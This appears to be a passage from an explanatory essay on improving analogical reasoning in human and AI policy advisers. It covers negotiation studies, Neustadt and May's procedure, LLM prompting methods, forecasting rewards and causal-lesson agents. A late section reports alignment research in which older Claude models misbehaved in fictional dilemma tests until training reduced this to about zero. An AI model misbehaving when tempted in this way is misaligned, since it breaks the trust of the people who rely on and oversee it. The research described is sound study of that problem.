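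An invented pair of cases shows why this might work. A farmer and a buyer disagree about the size of next year's harvest, and an actor and a studio disagree about how much a film will earn. Both pairs settle by letting the price depend on what happens. A student who reads only the farming case may remember it as a story about farming, but one who has to say what the two cases share must describe the deal itself, because crops and films each appear in only one case.

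Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner later repeated the exercise with teams. Teams that compared two cases were again more likely to use the strategy in a new negotiation, while teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than untrained teams. This suggests that reading historical case studies one at a time may not be an effective way to learn from them.

Comparison also seems to help with retrieval, which is where people do worst. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that people who compared two negotiations were better at recalling an older case with the same structure. An official could therefore compare today's crisis with one similar case before asking what else it resembles.

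The method has limits. Rattley, in *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training*, found that other short exercises with examples also taught negotiating strategies, but found only limited support for using such training to make people notice ethical issues. In the negotiation experiments, both cases also contained a strategy worth learning. An official who compares Munich with the Rhineland will learn a clear lesson about Hitler, but it may be the wrong lesson for Suez.

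### Neustadt and May's procedure

May and Neustadt set out their remedy for governments in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Harvard's Applied History Project still treats as its foundation, according to the Belfer Center. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes its main steps:

1. List what you know about the situation, what is unclear and what you presume.
2. When somebody proposes an analogy, list the likenesses and differences. May thought a comparison needed more discussion if people couldn't name at least three of each.
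3. Put odds on the outcome you expect.
4. Ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after a public health expert who asked something similar before the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.

Donato suggests that the procedure might have helped in 2009, when the Obama administration was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan. Officials knew that the United States had sent about 30,000 extra troops to Iraq in 2007 and that violence there had fallen sharply. It was unclear how much of the fall was due to the troops, and supporters of the plan presumed that Afghan villagers would side with the government once soldiers protected them.

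| | Iraq, 2007 | Afghanistan, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Insurgents fight a weak government that America supports | The same |
| Likeness | American troops try to protect civilians, not only to hunt insurgents | The same |
| Likeness | Supporters of the plan want tens of thousands more troops | The same |
| Difference | Many Sunni tribes had already turned against al-Qaeda | No comparable movement against the Taliban |
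| Difference | Much of the fighting is in and around cities | Most people live in scattered villages |
| Difference | Insurgents have less safety across the border | The Taliban can retreat into Pakistan |

The comparison passes May's test of three likenesses and three differences. But the likenesses describe the problem and the American plan, while the differences all affect whether the plan would work. One difference is that the tribes could tell the Americans who the insurgents were.

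Alexander's question gives officials a way to act on the list. Here, the question is what would make the administration stop expecting the troops to work as they had in Iraq. One possible answer is that few local groups have changed sides after a year. If officials write that down before the troops leave, they will find it harder to explain away such a result later.

Obama sent about 30,000 more troops, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. This outcome doesn't show that the procedure would have prevented a mistake, because anyone filling in the table today knows which differences to look for. Donato's main success story, the Cuban missile crisis, is also weak evidence for the procedure. Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies and dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade, but they did so more than 20 years before Neustadt and May published the procedure. Kennedy also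 consulted widely and tried to see the crisis from the Soviet side.

There seems to be no published test of whether the procedure improves an adviser model's advice. In the legal experiments, models were much better at listing differences than at picking out the ones that mattered. A better prompt might therefore instruct the model to check whether removing each difference would change the recommendation.

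### Asking a model to recall its own examples

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler kind of prompt, called analogical prompting, in which the model first recalls a few relevant problems, solves them, and then solves the new one. In one question, an airline has three steak and three fish meals for a crew of six, and the model has to find the chance that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container, which share little with the meal question except its structure, and then correctly calculated 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

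On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% with this prompt and 75.8% when told only to think step by step. On the harder MATH set, it scored 37.3% and 33.9% respectively.

Having the model identify the core concept before recalling examples also helped in programming contests. One problem asked where to cut a list of numbers so that both parts have the same product. Without the extra step, GPT-3.5 tended to recall problems about palindromes, which look similar but need a different method. With it, the model recalled problems about running products. The share of programs that worked rose only slightly, from 13% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 17% to 19% for GPT-4.

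#### Photosynthesis and arithmetic

If analogical prompting works by analogy, irrelevant examples should help less than relevant ones. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relevant or Random* by changing what the prompt told GPT-3.5 to recall. In one version, the model answered biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works, before doing the maths.

| Examples the model wrote first | GSM8K | MATH | Five other reasoning tasks |
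|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random problems of the same type as the task | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples gave the best results on the logic, sorting and similar tasks in the last column, but the worst on both sets of maths problems. Qin and colleagues found a likely reason when they checked 50 examples of each kind by hand for the MATH set. The relevant examples were harder, and GPT-3.5 had solved only 62% of them correctly, compared with 86% of the random maths problems, so more of the relevant examples it was given contained its own mistakes.

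Qin and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 the same examples with answers from GPT-4, which were mostly right. With relevant examples, its score rose from 71.2% to 75.2% on GSM8K and from 37.0% to 44.4% on MATH. They concluded that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance does not, but their figures don't quite support the claim about relevance. With GPT-4's answers, GPT-3.5 scored 44.4% on MATH when the examples were relevant and 40.0% when they were random maths problems. With samples of about 500 problems, the gap could be chance, but it would also be expected if a good analogy helps only when its solution is correct.

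It is also unclear whether the biology questions helped at all. Qin and colleagues didn't test a prompt with no examples. Their 75.3% is close to the 75.8% that Yasunaga and colleagues got on the same benchmark just by asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the biology may have been harmless padding. (The two studies used different samples, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5.)

Some of the benefit of analogical prompting may therefore come from writing worked solutions rather than from transferring anything between problems. Consistent with this, Yasunaga and colleagues found that the model's examples were irrelevant or wrong in 15 of 50 problems it solved. In 8 of 50 problems it failed to solve, it had relied too heavily on one example.

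These are old models, and current reasoning models write out their working without such prompts. Newer work uses more elaborate procedures, such as ConceptSIR, which tests each analogy by running a program. The problem with wrong examples would be worse in political advice, because historians still disagree about what lessons to draw from Munich, while a wrong answer to a maths problem is easy to correct. An official who asks a model for three precedents should at least check what happened in each of them before reading the advice.

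### Extracting the structure first

A different approach is to remove the surface details before comparing anything. Khojasteh and colleagues built a system called YARN that does this for stories. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each story into short events.
2. It rewrites each event in general terms and labels its role and its place in the story.
3. A separate program compares the rewritten events and gives each event at most one partner in the other story.
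4. The program adds up the similarities and picks the candidate with the highest total.

For the story of Johnny, who works hard and gets a raise, the second step produces descriptions like these:

| Event | General meaning | Role | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny had too many projects | Tasks workload | Struggle | Main event |
| Johnny kept working hard | Work dedication | Effort | Action |
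| Johnny's boss offered a raise | Work reward | Gain | Conclusion |

"Tasks workload" can now pair with "relationship loss" in the story about the breakup, since both are struggles and both are the main event.

The program compares events two at a time. If a₁ and a₂ are events in one story and b₁ and b₂ are events in the other, then in the basic version:

score = ½ × [similarity(a₁, b₁) + similarity(a₂, b₂)]

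It starts from the highest-scoring combination and adds others in order, skipping any that would give an event two partners.

The table shows the share of far analogies each method got right, where guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the original events | 24% | 20% |
| Mapping the rewritten events | 47% | 46% |
| Asking the model directly | 52% | 42% |
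| Asking it directly, with step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 41% |

Rewriting the events roughly doubled the mapping program's score, which is good evidence that surface details had been lowering it. But the score is still slightly worse than a coin toss, and for Qwen it is worse than the score from asking the model directly. On near analogies, Qwen also did better when asked directly with step-by-step reasoning (79%) than with YARN (at most 69%).

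The model sometimes stayed too close to the original words, turning "their second anniversary is tomorrow" into "relationship anniversary" when the point was that things had ended well. It also had trouble telling causes from effects. A torn jacket may be the start of a problem or the result of one, and the right label depends on what came before. The mapping program then made its own mistakes, such as treating "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar because they share words, when the difference between reward and rejection is what matters in Johnny's case.

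In an early trial, Khojasteh and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a program that detects contradictions. The program chose correctly 60% of the time when the correct answer was a far analogy and the distractor a near one. Reducing each whole story to a single abstract phrase also got Qwen above 50% on every combination of near and far stories. Such a reduction may suit a benchmark built on proverbs better than it suits advice.

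Both models are small, and much larger ones such as GPT-5.2 already rank these stories well without YARN. For an adviser model, YARN's readable intermediate steps may be more useful than better rankings. If a system had rewritten Nasser's seizure of the canal as "first step in a plan of conquest", an official could have asked for the evidence before the comparison with Hitler began. Nobody has yet shown that officials would catch such errors, though.

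#### Analogies for scientists

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, also extract structure first, but they use it to find more sources rather than to choose between them. A model lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then looks for another field with some of the same relations. They then use a second prompt to search that field for a method.

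One problem was to locate the sources of electrical signals in the brain. The model matched the sources to earthquakes, the brain tissue to the earth's crust and the signals to seismic waves. In both fields, waves travel from a hidden source through uneven material to sensors outside. The search then returned a method that seismologists use to locate earthquakes.

Without analogies, the models kept repeating the same ideas. Shen and colleagues measured variety with a score that works roughly like a count of distinct items. They collected 150 proposals for each problem, and the variety of fields these came from scored only 2.6. Explicitly asking for solutions from other fields raised this score to 2.8, whereas asking for analogies roughly doubled it. The variety of the solutions themselves rose by 90% to 173%. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that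 models' analogies also come from a narrow range of fields, so asking for analogies probably reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The analogies also led to less familiar ideas:

| Model | Novel solutions, plain request | Novel solutions, using analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 68.8% |

A language model judged the novelty, but people agreed with the general result. They found the analogy-based solution more novel than one produced by asking for other fields 78% of the time, and considered it reasonable 67% of the time.

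A scientist can tolerate a third of the suggestions being unreasonable, because a bad one only wastes an afternoon or leads to a failed experiment. Shen and colleagues tested some of the ideas on four biomedical problems, with good results. But a minister deciding how to respond to a blockade can't test several responses before choosing one.

Still, the extraction step might help retrieve precedents. An official could ask for cases in which a government took over a foreign-owned asset and outsiders had to guess whether it would take more, instead of asking which event Suez resembles. That description might bring up Mexico as well as Munich. Using the step for historical advice is only a proposal, and somebody would still have to reject the bad matches, which older models rarely did when asked to criticise their own lists of historical parallels.

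### Rewarding forecasts that come true

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Training could change what it does by default, and forecasting offers a convenient reward, because events eventually show which forecasts were right. The training works roughly like this:

1. The model gets a question whose answer it can't have seen, along with news from before the event.
2. It writes out its reasoning and gives a probability, several times over.
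3. A program scores each probability against what happened.
4. Training makes the answers with higher scores more likely in future.

A common score is the squared error. If the model says p and the real chance is q, its expected error is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = q, so the model does best in the long run by giving an honest probability instead of exaggerating its confidence.

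In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 forecasting questions. The average of seven of its forecasts had a squared error of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. These averaged forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1 and better calibrated, meaning that events rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time.

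Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to questions without a yes-or-no answer in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They generated questions automatically from news stories. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at predicting events from May to August 2025.

These results are encouraging for forecasting, but neither study rewarded a model for choosing a good precedent. A reward for outcomes depends only on the final probability an answer gives. Suppose one answer gives an 80% chance that the general will take the next port because he has signed the orders, and another gives 80% because he reminds the model of Hitler. If he takes the port, both answers earn the same reward. Turtel and colleagues also penalized gibberish and missing reasons, but they didn't penalize bad reasons.

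Training on enough varied questions should make a model rely less on surface resemblance, because generals who merely look like Hitler will often stop at one port, and predictions based on the resemblance will then be wrong. This correction fails if the training questions share the same bias. If most of the uniformed rulers in them did go on to seize more, training would strengthen the model's reliance on the uniform. The correction is also weakest for wars and financial crises, which are too rare to supply many questions.

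Advice is also harder to check than a forecast of what will happen. A minister wants to know what would happen under each option, but only the result of the chosen option can be observed. If the neighbours send troops and the general goes no further, nobody learns whether he would have stopped anyway.

#### Keeping lessons and revising them

Some of this may be easier to check if the system stores its causal lessons where people can read them. Wu and Lu (2026), in *CauProphet*, built an agent that does this without changing the underlying model. It records what seems to cause what, under which conditions, and updates its confidence as evidence arrives. Each piece of evidence has a weight, and the confidence p in a lesson is:

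L = starting value + supporting weights − contradicting weights

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

For example, the lesson might be that an unpunished seizure leads to another. If the starting value is 0 and each case has an invented weight of 1, three supporting cases and one contradicting case give an L of 2 and a p of 0.88. A second contradicting case would lower p to 0.73.

In a financial test, the agent learned that shares with unusually low trading volume tended to do better the next day. When later results showed that this held only in some periods, the agent added that to its explanation. Advisers that draw on history could also record when a lesson may not apply. For example, a lesson from the 1930s should mention that nuclear weapons did not exist then.

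On 24 questions about real events, the agent's accuracy before the outcome was 28.6%, compared with 21.3% for a simpler agent. The difference is fewer than two questions, so it could easily be chance. The formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The model itself classifies each piece as supporting the lesson or not, so an agent that treats every dictator as another Hitler might count every crisis as support.

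### Training on contrasting cases

A more direct method would train the model on pairs of briefings like those in the port test. One pair would differ only in surface details, and the other in the deciding cause. The model would get a reward only when it handled both pairs correctly.

Scoring the pairs together matters because a model that always recommended intervention would be right on both the original briefing and the surface version. It would get two thirds of the marks if each briefing were scored separately, but none under joint scoring. Joint scoring also brings the training closer to what worked for the negotiation students, who had to compare cases instead of studying them separately.

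For political and investment advice, this too seems to be only a proposal. It would need many pairs on which experts agreed, and such agreement is hard to get. The model might also learn a shortcut from the way people write the pairs. For example, if the decisive fact were always a report about the ruler's orders, the model could learn to look for orders and ignore an alliance that mattered more.

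### Would the training spread to new cases?

Anthropic's research on alignment training, which tries to give models good values and conduct, provides some indirect evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. The training therefore carried over from giving advice to being tempted, which is quite a different situation. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it raised the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

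Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of some training spread while the effects of other training didn't, and Lindsey was describing only what often happens. But Lindsey's account is a reason not to expect the earlier study's best result every time.

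Neither source is about analogies, and learning to compare causes may not generalize in the same way as learning to behave well. If it does, a ministry that trained a model on hundreds of port briefings could end up with a model that was good only at port briefings. The ministry would probably do better to include medical, legal and business cases, and to have the model explain why each difference matters. It could then leave one subject out of the training and test the model on it. If a model trained only on medical and legal cases stopped responding to the general's uniform and started responding to his orders, that would be good evidence that it had learned something about comparison in general.
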